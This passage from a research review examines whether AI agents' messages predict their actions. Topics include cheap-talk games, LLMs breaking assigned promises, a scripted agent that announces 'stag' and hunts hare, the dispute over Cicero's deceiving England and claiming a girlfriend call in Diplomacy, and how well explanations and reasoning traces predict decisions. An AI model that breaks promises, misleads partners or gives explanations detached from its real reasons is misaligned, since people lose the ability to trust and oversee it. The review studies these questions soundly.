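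Computer tests on standard planning problems helped explain the ranking. Actions that directly affected the goal were on average the most informative to announce, followed by those that best distinguished the robot's beliefs and plan from the alternatives. These actions tend to come late in a plan, which is why announcing the plan in reverse order worked as well as using the ranking for the first 10% of the announcements. Persiani and Hellström reason that a rational agent would not achieve one goal and then pursue a different one, so an observer who knows the final steps can infer much of what came before.

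This result depends on what the observer wants to know. Participants in the study had to identify the goal, which favours announcements that nearly name it. A colleague in the same corridor might care more about where the robot will move in the next few seconds, and the first step of the plan could then be the most useful thing to announce.

Participants also could not watch the robot carry out its plan, so the experiment compared sets of messages only with one another. It did not measure how much the messages would add for someone who could see the robot move. A first movement that was "legible", in Chakraborti and colleagues' terms, might already rule out two of the doors.

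### Whether higher trust means better information

Le Guillou and colleagues suggest that people trusted the program more because its displayed intentions made it easier to predict. Participants also pressed fewer keys and rated fluency slightly higher, which is consistent with this explanation. The researchers considered whether participants had instead left more of the work to the program, but think this less likely because its actual contribution would then have risen too. They did not ask participants to predict what the program would do next, so the predictability explanation remains untested. Persiani and Hellström asked for predictions but did not measure trust.

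A display could raise trust for other reasons, such as making the agent seem more deliberate or the game more pleasant. Likewise, a pedestrian's confidence in a car's display does not reliably predict whether the car will stop.

Trust and information can also move independently. Suppose an agent in the kitchen game will finish 50 of 100 orders in time if left alone, and a player has to decide which orders to take over. If she leaves 50 to the agent at random, she can expect to make the right decision 50 times. If a friendly display persuades her to leave it 80 at random, she trusts it more and is still right only 50 times: 40 of the orders she leaves get finished, and she rightly takes over 10 others. Suppose instead that the messages help her to pick out the doomed orders. She might leave the agent 50 orders, of which it finishes 45, and rightly take over 45 of the rest. She would then be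 right 90 times while relying on the agent no more than she did at the start. (A developer who decides which of a coding agent's reports to check faces a similar choice.)

To separate the two, an experimenter could stop the kitchen game at unannounced moments and ask players what the agent will do next and whether it will finish the current order. One group would see a display of the agent's intentions, a second would see no display, and a third would see an equally lively display that described only what the agent was visibly doing. If the redundant display raised trust as much as the display of intentions, the information about the agent's plans could not be the reason. Comparing the groups' prediction accuracy at the same moments, after the same actions, would show how much the intentions added to what players could see for themselves.

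The experiment should also test each kind of display with both a competent and an incompetent agent. Researchers could then make the comparison that the subtitle of Le Guillou and colleagues' paper implies, between the effects of communication and performance on trust. They could also check whether players trust the competent agent more. If players learn from a display of intentions, they should trust the incompetent agent less when they see that it is about to put the wrong ingredient in the pot.

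## Non-binding announcements in simple games

A hint in Hanabi uses up a turn and a token, and the players want the same result. But many messages between software agents use up nothing and bind nobody, and the agents may have conflicting interests. Economists call such messages cheap talk and study them in small games with fixed payoffs, where they can work out beforehand who would gain from a lie.

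Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that non-binding talk is sometimes credible but doesn't reliably lead to good outcomes. In their main example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and her employer must give her a demanding or an undemanding job. If she would enjoy only the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability. If ability instead varies along a range and she wants to exaggerate only a little, the employer can still learn roughly how able she is, for instance that she is in the upper part of the range, because claiming the next category up would land her in a job she couldn't handle.

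Cheap talk can also fail when nobody has a reason to lie. If the employer ignores whatever Sally says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if her words are random, the employer is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd in a case like Sally's, where the two sides share a language and want the same thing.

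### Two tests of a promise

A claim is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. Sally's claim to have high ability is self-signalling if she wants the job that suits her ability, but not if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability.

A speaker who promises to make a particular move next can still change her mind. Her promise is self-committing if she would want to keep it once the listener believed it.

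The table shows one player's points in four games that language models played in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026). Both players choose A or B at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A means cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, A means hunting the stag, which takes both players, and B means settling for a hare.

| Game | Both play A | She plays A, partner B | She plays B, partner A | Both play B |
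|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to play A fails both tests. The speaker never wants to keep it, because breaking it earns her 5 points instead of 3 if her partner plays A, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner plays B. She would still like the partner to believe it, since a partner who responded by playing A would raise her score from 1 to 5.

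The same promise is self-committing in the Stag Hunt. A partner who believes the promise does best by hunting the stag too, and the speaker then gets 5 for keeping her word and 3 for breaking it. But the promise isn't self-signalling, because a speaker who intends to hunt hare also does better if her partner hunts the stag (3 points instead of 1). Honest and dishonest speakers would both make the promise, so the listener can't use it to tell them apart. It may still work, because a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to keep her word. The listener also doesn't need to be very confident, since hunting the stag is the better choice whenever the chance that the speaker will do so is above one in three.

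In Harmony, A is better whatever the partner does, so a promise to play A adds no information for a listener who knows the payoffs and expects the speaker to follow her interests. In Snowdrift, a player would rather announce B, because a partner who believes the announcement does best by playing A.

### What messages changed in repeated play

Lorè and colleagues tested four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Pairs of agents played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. In half of the pairs, each agent wrote one short sentence per round, and both sentences appeared before either agent moved. The researchers also varied the story around the game, such as two firms or two friends. They ran 100 pairs for each combination of model, game and story, both with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

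The next table gives averages over the four models, first without messages and then with them. The figures for changed moves are averages of the rates Lorè and colleagues report for each model.

| Game | Agents playing A | Both playing A | Points per round | Moves that differed from the agent's last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% → 82% | 42% → 72% | 2.3 → 2.7 | 69% → 23% |
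| Stag Hunt | 71% → 89% | 56% → 83% | 3.4 → 4.4 | 54% → 15% |
| Snowdrift | 62% → 84% | 48% → 75% | 2.2 → 2.8 | 74% → 22% |
| Harmony | 70% → 90% | 58% → 83% | 3.4 → 4.4 | 58% → 15% |

The rise in cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is compatible with the theory, because the two tests above assume a single round. If the partner responds to a broken promise by playing B for the rest of the game, a speaker who breaks her promise gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). She therefore does better to keep the promise if she expects more than one further round.

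The Harmony result is harder to explain as an exchange of information. A is an agent's best move whatever its partner does, yet agents without messages played it only 70% of the time. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents alternated between A and B, changing their move at all nine opportunities. Gemma and Falcon played A in 86% to 93% of rounds in Harmony and the Stag Hunt without messages, and messages changed those rates by less than two percentage points. So almost all of the improvement in these two games came from Qwen and Granite no longer alternating. Lorè and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have been avoiding whatever action they had last produced.

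Play can become more stable without becoming more predictable. Without messages, guessing that Qwen would play the opposite of its last move was right 94% of the time. With messages, guessing that it would repeat its last move was right 89% of the time. Granite also became less predictable by this method (from 92% to 82%), while Gemma and Falcon became more predictable.

Lorè and colleagues did not test whether a message helped predict its sender's move once the earlier moves were known. They instructed agents not to reveal their choice of action in the message, so the messages were at most hints about intentions. A researcher could run this test on the 9,600 games with messages by predicting each move from the earlier moves alone, then adding the sender's latest message and checking whether accuracy improved.

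### Signalling and listening

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, in which a message is related to what its sender does, from positive listening, in which a message influences what its receiver does. They found that artificial agents can show positive signalling with almost no positive listening.

Researchers trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning on games whose payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents saw the payoffs and exchanged symbols with no preset meaning before moving. The researchers then calculated speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In games with two actions per player, speaker consistency averaged 0.202, where zero would mean no relationship, so one agent seemed to have learned to announce its moves.

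The partners, however, were ignoring the announcements. When Lowe and colleagues substituted different messages, the partner's action barely changed in 89% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight. When they repeated the training with every message replaced by a random symbol before it reached the partner, speaker consistency was still 0.198, even though no message could be useful.

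The correlation came from the agents' design, in which a single neural network produced both the action and the message. To choose good actions, the network had to sort situations by the action they called for, and the part that produced messages used the same sorting. When separate networks produced actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

Lowe and colleagues also trained a program to predict an agent's move from the payoffs, and it did about as well without the agent's message as with it. By the definition in the opening section, these messages carried information about the action but added little for an observer who could see the payoffs. A high correlation between what an agent announces and what it does is therefore weak evidence that the announcements are useful.

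In a follow-up experiment, Lorè and colleagues found listening without signalling. They took decisions from recorded games, replaced only the latest message, and calculated how likely the model was to change its move between rounds. Compared with no message, the partner's real message lowered this probability by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 4.4 for Falcon. An unrelated text about the colour of the sky and the number of sides on a square lowered it by 7.4 and 4.8 points. The content of the partner's message therefore had no measurable steadying effect on Falcon's play, but it accounted for about half of the effect on Qwen's.

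The content of messages still affected the models' moves. The unrelated text, when presented as a message from the partner, made all four models more likely to change their moves. The effect of a message also depended on what the partner had just played. If the partner had just played A, a statement of selfish intent made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to change its move than a statement of cooperative intent did. If the partner had just played B, the selfish statement made Gemma 24.3 points less likely to change its move than the cooperative one did.

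In these replays, the partner's latest message had almost no effect on Granite, although messages had reduced its switching by 73.5 points over whole games. Lorè and colleagues think the whole-game effect may have built up through earlier messages and the agent's own writing.

### Promises that the models did not write

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, compared announcements with moves. They had nine models, mostly from 2025, play six games once each in groups of three to five. The researchers chose the promises themselves. In each prompt, they told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises.

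The table gives each model's rate, along with its rates in two of the games, averaged over the three group sizes. In the Public Goods game, players can put up to five tokens into a pool, which grows by half before the group shares it equally. In the Diner's Dilemma, players each choose a cheap or an expensive dish and split the restaurant bill equally.

| Model | All six games | Public Goods | Diner's Dilemma |
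|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 82% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 37% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 83% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 50% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 29% | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% | 34% |

These rates depend heavily on which promises the researchers assigned. In the three-player Public Goods game, a token in the pool returns only half a token to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player contributes nothing. The assigned promises ranged evenly from zero to five tokens. A player who ignored its promises and never contributed would therefore break five out of six, or 83%. In the Diner's Dilemma, a player who always ordered the expensive dish would break half of its promises. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini match both figures, which suggests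 that the promises had no influence on their moves and would not have helped an observer predict them. Qwen3-30B kept every promise in the Public Goods game, so an observer could have predicted its contribution from the announcement.

A model's announcements can also predict its actions when it always does the opposite of what it announces. In a game about whether to visit a bar that is fun only when fewer than half of the players go, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went against its assigned announcement in all 14 scenarios with three or four players.

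Shi and colleagues also sorted broken promises by who would gain if the other players kept theirs, and calculated each rate only over cases where the game made that kind possible. Models broke their promises in 72.9% of the cases where they could gain without harming the group, and in 38.4% of those where they could gain at the group's expense. The rate was 27.7% where breaking a promise would help the group at the model's own expense, and 19.3% where it would help neither. The lower rate when the group would be harmed may partly reflect other features of the games rather than restraint, because the two kinds of opportunity arose mostly in different games.

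The models' written reasoning would often not have alerted a reader to a broken promise. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most models, the majority of it barely acknowledged the departure from the promise or didn't acknowledge it at all. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly maximising their payoff without reflection or deliberate deception. A model also has less reason to mention a promise that it did not make.

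### A speaker who announces "stag" and hunts hare

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou studied how models respond when a speaker is unreliable. Four agents, each running a different model, played five rounds of a Stag Hunt, and each broadcast a single word before every move. If all four hunted the stag, they got 10 points each. Otherwise, the stag hunters got nothing. A hare hunter always got 3 points, so it gained nothing from misleading the others. El Mir and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a one-word broadcast to this game raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

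In some games, a script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare replaced one agent, so the other three could never succeed at hunting stag. In the first round, when they had only the announcements to go on, they hunted stag 98% of the time. After they saw what the script had done, the rate fell to 43% in the second round and 38% in the last. In groups without the script, it was still 85% in the last round.

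The models behind this average differed sharply. In the main group of models, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 switched permanently to hare after the first betrayal in every game, while Qwen2.5 did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama 3.3 in 3 of 13. Across all the experiments, only 16% to 21% of Qwen's and Llama's reasoning traces mentioned a betrayal, compared with 88% to 92% for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet 4.6, another model that tended to switch. In one last-round example, Qwen noted that a player had repeatedly announced cooperation and hunted hare, but then suggested that the cooperative messages might indicate growing trust. Models that switched earned 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for those that persisted. After the first round, the script's past moves perfectly predicted its next move, while its announcements misled any agent that still relied on them.

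Agents sometimes cooperated without hearing from everyone. When each agent saw messages from only two of the other three and did not know that any were missing, all of them hunted the stag in every round. When the prompt disclosed that some messages were hidden, the rate fell to 35%. El Mir and colleagues attribute the fall to agents' reasoning about the players they could not hear. However, the prompt that disclosed the restriction also included a question about whether it was safe to cooperate, and the other prompt left out the number of players. Either difference could have contributed to the fall.

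### Why the results differ

Lorè and colleagues found that free talk made models more cooperative, while Shi and colleagues found that models routinely disregarded what they had announced. These results are compatible because Lorè and colleagues compared games with and without messages, whereas Shi and colleagues compared a model's move with the promise it had been assigned. Two agents can cooperate more after exchanging friendly messages even if neither message helps predict its sender's next move.

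The incentives also differed. Agents in the ten-round games could lose later points by exploiting their partner, whereas Shi and colleagues' models played once and faced no consequences. El Mir and colleagues' agents played several rounds and had no reason to lie, which is probably why they trusted one another's words until the script gave them a reason for distrust. The models also differed, and nobody has run the same model through all three set-ups.

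Whether a model wrote its own promise may matter most when the promise is broken. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. But a model that intends to keep its tokens could announce that it will contribute nothing, which would be true and informative. It could also promise all five tokens to encourage the others to contribute, then keep its own. El Mir and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that models break their own word. In one first round, GPT-4o observed that all the players had announced some version of "stag", then hunted hare because one of them might not mean it.

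## Cicero's messages and moves in Diplomacy

Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, wrote its own promises, unlike Shi and colleagues' models, which broke promises that someone else had written for them. Cicero also planned its moves as a list of orders before it wrote a message, so researchers can compare the message with both that plan and the move that followed.

Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding the armies and fleets of a European power. They compete for 34 regions called supply centres, and anyone who controls 18 of them wins outright. Equal forces block each other, so a unit usually needs support from other units to take an occupied region, and that support can come from another player's units. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Then everyone submits orders simultaneously, and nothing obliges them to do what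 they said. Game theorists call such non-binding messages cheap talk, although a player who breaks a promise has to deal with the same people on the next turn.

### From plan to message

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero divided the work between a planning module and a dialogue model. The planning module first predicted the other players' moves. It started from what people tend to do after a given conversation, then shifted the prediction towards moves that would benefit the player, so a promise that went against that player's interests counted for less.

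Cicero then chose the orders a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

Here u(a) is the share of the final score, from 0 to 1, that Cicero expected from those orders. The second term favours orders that fit the conversation, since τ(a) is the estimated probability that a person in Cicero's position would give them after the same messages. But the weight λ was only 0.003, so what Cicero had said earlier made little difference unless the options had nearly equal expected scores. If the conversation makes keeping a promise ten times as likely as breaking it, keeping it gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. Cicero would therefore break the promise if it expected to gain more than 0.7 percentage points of the final score (the average player scores 14.3%).

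The planner passed the dialogue model an "intent", which combined Cicero's own orders with plausible orders for the recipient that would suit Cicero. The dialogue model learned to write messages that matched these orders by training on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games, with each message labelled with the orders it seemed to imply. When training the labelling model, the researchers left out the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied, to keep lies from distorting the labels.

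Diplomacy experts on the team judged that 93% of unfiltered messages in 126 situations were consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board state but no intents. A filter then discarded messages that made the intended orders seem less likely. Of 1,013 test messages from an early version, 20 contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of these but also discarded 24% of the other messages, so roughly one in every 100 remaining messages would contradict the plan.

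Another filter estimated how the recipient would react to each candidate message and could reject those that lowered Cicero's expected score, for example by revealing an attack. Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Cicero researcher Noam Brown as saying the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

### True when sent, false when the orders appear

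Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, Cicero is playing France and has just proposed a truce to England. It plans to withdraw its fleet to the North Atlantic if England agrees, and to attack Edinburgh with the same fleet if the reply is hostile. If Cicero promised to withdraw and then received a hostile reply, the promise would have matched its plan when sent but would be false by the time the orders appeared.

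England would at least have some idea why. But the message that changes the plan can also come from a third player, in a conversation England cannot see, and Cicero had no mechanism for sending England a correction. The component that decided when to write took the board and the conversations as input, but not the current plan. The team added rules to prompt more messages, but these covered opening contacts and opportunities to cooperate, not broken promises.

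Some messages may already have been out of date when Cicero sent them. To keep up with five-minute turns, the team ran each conversation on a separate machine, and Cicero did not restart a message it was preparing when a different player wrote.

Cicero's promises about later turns had even less planning behind them. The planner chose orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitated human players generated the later ones. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the whole game. Human players might keep a promise to protect an alliance even when breaking it would help them that turn, but Cicero's planner did not account for this.

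### The dispute over its honesty

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Meta did not tell them in advance that they were facing an AI. Cicero scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues reported that it did this while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

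Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *AI Deception*. They concluded from the game transcripts that Cicero had engaged in premeditated deception. Their main example is Game 438141, in which Cicero, playing France, first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

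In another game, Cicero played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia by attacking. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria. This is a reasonable motive for a pre-emptive attack, but the reply is poor evidence of why Cicero attacked, because the dialogue model received the board, the conversation and the intended orders, but not the planner's calculations. The explanation may simply be what a human player would have written.

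Meta maintains that Cicero's messages were sincere but its plans changed. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, as saying that all its messages "correspond to actions it currently plans to take", though those plans sometimes change. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, said in an online discussion through the account MetaAI_Official that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them.

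"All" is too strong because, according to the team's own paper, Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. The defence also doesn't cover statements unrelated to moves, such as Cicero's claim to another player, after a ten-minute breakdown, that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea episode, because Cicero had arranged the attack with Germany before it promised England anything. The order of the messages rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that Cicero planned to protect England and later changed its plan. But it does not establish what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. A system that makes a new plan after every message could have switched from attack to defence and back. The transcripts alone cannot exclude this, though it may sound contrived.

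The intended orders attached to the message to England would largely settle whether Cicero's promise was sincere when it was made. If they were compatible with defending England, the promise was sincere in Meta's sense and Cicero replanned afterwards. If they already included the attack, the promise was false when Cicero sent it, and a later change of plan would not explain the attack.

A false promise could still be a writing error that the filter missed. To distinguish an error from deception, a researcher would also need the rejected messages and their scores. If the software rejected honest messages because they would have made England suspicious, and let the false promise through, then the promise's effect on England would be part of the reason Cicero sent it. A researcher could also run the position many times and check whether false promises became more common when they helped Cicero.

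A cruder test uses only the messages and orders. If replanning causes most broken promises, Cicero should break fewer of the promises it makes just before the deadline than of those it makes early in the turn, because less can happen before orders are due. Planned deception would not produce this pattern. A human opponent could therefore protect herself against replanning, but not against planned deception, by asking for confirmation in the last minute.

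Part of the disagreement is about what "deception" means. Park and colleagues define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they do not require the system to have beliefs or goals. By that definition, a program that regularly breaks its promises without telling its allies might be deceptive even if every message matched its plan when sent. Calling the deception "premeditated" is a stronger claim, and it depends on what the program planned when it sent the message.

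### Comparing promises with first plans and final orders

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured broken promises in 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. They collected 27,665 messages. Before each round of talks, the human players entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers logged Cicero's intended moves. The researchers could then compare these first plans with each player's messages and final orders.

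The researchers had to extract promises from ordinary English. Annotators took 8,878 utterances from earlier games and marked them up in abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. About half contained no intended move. The researchers used the annotated utterances to train a program that converted new messages into moves.

Suppose England suggests that Germany move a fleet to Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany's final orders don't include that move, the method counts a broken commitment. If Germany makes the move and had not planned it before the talks, the method counts this as successful persuasion by England. The last column of the table shows how often attempts at persuasion succeeded.

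| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Persuasion success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

By this count, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people did to one another. But the count is rough. In an accuracy check, only 51% of the broken commitments the method flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also misses vague promises, such as an agreement to form an alliance.

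The percentages are also shares of all messages, not of promises. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, while people sent about 107. If a larger share of Cicero's messages were small talk, its rate per promise could be as high as a human's. The figures don't show how often promises are kept, which is what a player who has just received one needs to know.

They also don't settle the dispute with Park and colleagues. The method compares a promise with the final orders, not with the sender's plan when the message was sent, so it can't distinguish lying from replanning. Wongkamjan and colleagues call both deception because both leave the listener with a false belief.

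The human players also marked their own lies, which made up about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to other people. They suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages and other humans in 7.1%, even though Cicero broke its commitments less often. They caught five of the 45 lies that other humans told them, little better than the roughly three they would have caught by marking the same number of messages at random. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) tries to help players by using Cicero's estimates of how good a position is to flag offers that are too good to be true.

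### Talk or tactics

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It occupied 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it had played only as well as the humans. Its persuasion rates suggest that its messages were not the main reason for the extra wins. Cicero and the human players attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages, but Cicero succeeded with people only half as often as other people did. Some of those successes may also be moves that the recipient would have chosen anyway.

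Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent full English messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves worked best, but they gained the three copies only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia, which is a middling position, gained 2.8 centres.

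In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, calls what Cicero says over a game "garbage" that does not reflect what it is doing. The low rate of broken commitments suggests this is too harsh, at least for messages that name a move. Conversation also changed Cicero's moves. Bakhtin and colleagues compared its league orders with those it would have given before each turn's talks. Talking raised the number of supported moves that Cicero successfully coordinated with another player from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for human players.

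Meta's own simulations also suggest that Cicero succeeded mainly through tactics, with some help from talk. Against six copies of Cicero, an equal player would score 14.3%. A version that neither sent messages nor took account of them scored 10.5%. A version that could talk, but had learned to evaluate positions only from human games, not self-play, scored 8.2%. Removing the intents and filters, so that messages no longer had a plan behind them, made no measurable difference (14.5%). Matching messages to plans may have made Cicero more honest, but it brought no advantage against these opponents.

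These simulations may understate how much talking helps against human players. A person who gets no reply from a neighbour has good reason to attack, so a silent Cicero might have done much worse in the league.

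## Explanations as predictors of a model's next decisions

When the human playing Russia asked Cicero why it had attacked, the part of the program that wrote the reply had no access to the calculations behind the attack. Researchers can rarely check an explanation against the real causes of a decision, but they can check whether it helps someone predict the system's next decisions, a property known as simulatability.

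In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this test to measure what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the decision. One of their questions describes a married woman with a bachelor's degree who works in an entry-level sales job, earns less than $3,000 a month and has been at the company for two years or less. The model has to say whether she is likely to leave soon. GPT-5.2 answered yes and named her short time at the company as the strongest risk factor. In a second version of the question, she has a postgraduate degree and has been there for three to five years. An observer who knows only that GPT-5.2 answered yes the first time has little idea whether these changes matter to the model. The explanation suggests that they do, and GPT-5.2 answered no to the second version.

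### How the score works

A predictor, which in this study was another language model, sees the first question, the model's answer and the second question, and forecasts the answer to the second. It then makes the forecast again with the explanation in view. The normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 78%, the NSG is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, so the predictors gained about 27% of the possible improvement. A rise from 90% to 98% is also eight points but scores 0.80. A negative score means the predictors did worse with the explanations than without them.

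Comparing against the baseline makes this a measure of added information as the opening section defines it, although the result depends on how well a particular predictor uses the explanation. It also shows only the net effect. In 100 forecasts with 30 baseline errors, accuracy would rise to 78% if the explanations corrected eight errors and did no harm, or if they corrected 18 and made ten correct forecasts wrong.

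Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets are tables about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The researchers turned each row into a short description and paired it with another row that differed in at most two features. Using existing rows avoids impossible cases that can arise when software edits one feature at a time, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. For the seventh dataset, Moral Machines, the researchers generated dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes.

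Every question had two possible answers. The 18 models under test wrote an explanation and listed the factors they considered most important, either before or after answering. Five language models, including four of those 18, tried to predict the tested model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

### What the explanations added

The explanations improved average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. That gives an NSG of 11% to 37%. The table shows some of the results, and its last column covers pairs on which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

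| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 31% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

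The smallest models had the least useful explanations, but size made no consistent difference among the commercial models. The subject mattered more than size, as the NSG averaged 42.8% across all models for diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning that its explanations made predictions less accurate.

No explanation could have brought accuracy to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and estimated that a perfect predictor could reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The NSG from these models' explanations was less than half of those values.

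Part of the improvement came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When a model had given the same answer to both questions, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly forecast a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% of the time with it. Its overall accuracy rose by 10.9 points. If models repeated their answer in at least 63% of pairs, which is plausible for such similar questions, the drop in these errors would account for the entire rise, and the explanations would not have helped gpt-oss-20b spot real changes. A rule that always forecast a repeated answer would avoid these errors without any explanation, so it would be a useful extra baseline.

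Stronger predictors also gained less. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations and improved by about five points with them, whereas the three weaker predictors started at 65% to 68% and improved by 11 or 12. The stronger pair's normalized gain was also smaller, at 23% to 24% compared with 33% to 36% for the others. The comparison is rough because the stronger predictors made only about a sixth as many forecasts in this analysis. Still, it seems that a capable predictor could work out some of the explanations' content from the question and answer alone.

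### Other baselines and reasoning traces

In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues tried a baseline in which the predictor saw only the second question. They then measured the gain from adding the first question, the model's answer and its explanation together. Qwen 3 0.6B showed the largest gain of any Qwen model, although it had the smallest under the standard baseline, which includes the first answer. It gave nearly the same answer to every question, so its first answer helped a great deal in predicting the second, and the explanation added little. Researchers who didn't use the standard baseline would have credited the explanation with information that the first answer already provided.

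Making behaviour more predictable can therefore lower the score. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with their own explanations, reports that changing a model's behaviour to fit its stated rules raised the accuracy of predictors that weren't shown the rules from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less for the rules to add. The paper notes that the NSG suits comparisons in which only the explanations change, so a lower score after training doesn't necessarily mean the explanations got worse.

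Another appendix reports a test in which predictors saw the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations. Supervisors often monitor these traces for signs of misbehaviour. For the Qwen models, whose full traces were available, the explanations consistently helped predictors more than the traces did. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the relevant factors may have been harder to find in the traces. The explanation prompt also asked directly for the factors that had influenced the decision. These results concern forecasts of the next answer, and traces might still be better for other purposes.

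The models also rated their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. Explanations improved forecasts by 11.9 points when confidence was high and 4.5 points when it was low, but the high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct.

### Explanations that precede a wrong forecast by every predictor

In one driving dilemma, a car carrying four men can continue into a concrete barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that staying on the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. In a second version, with the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices after citing a principle against actively causing harm.

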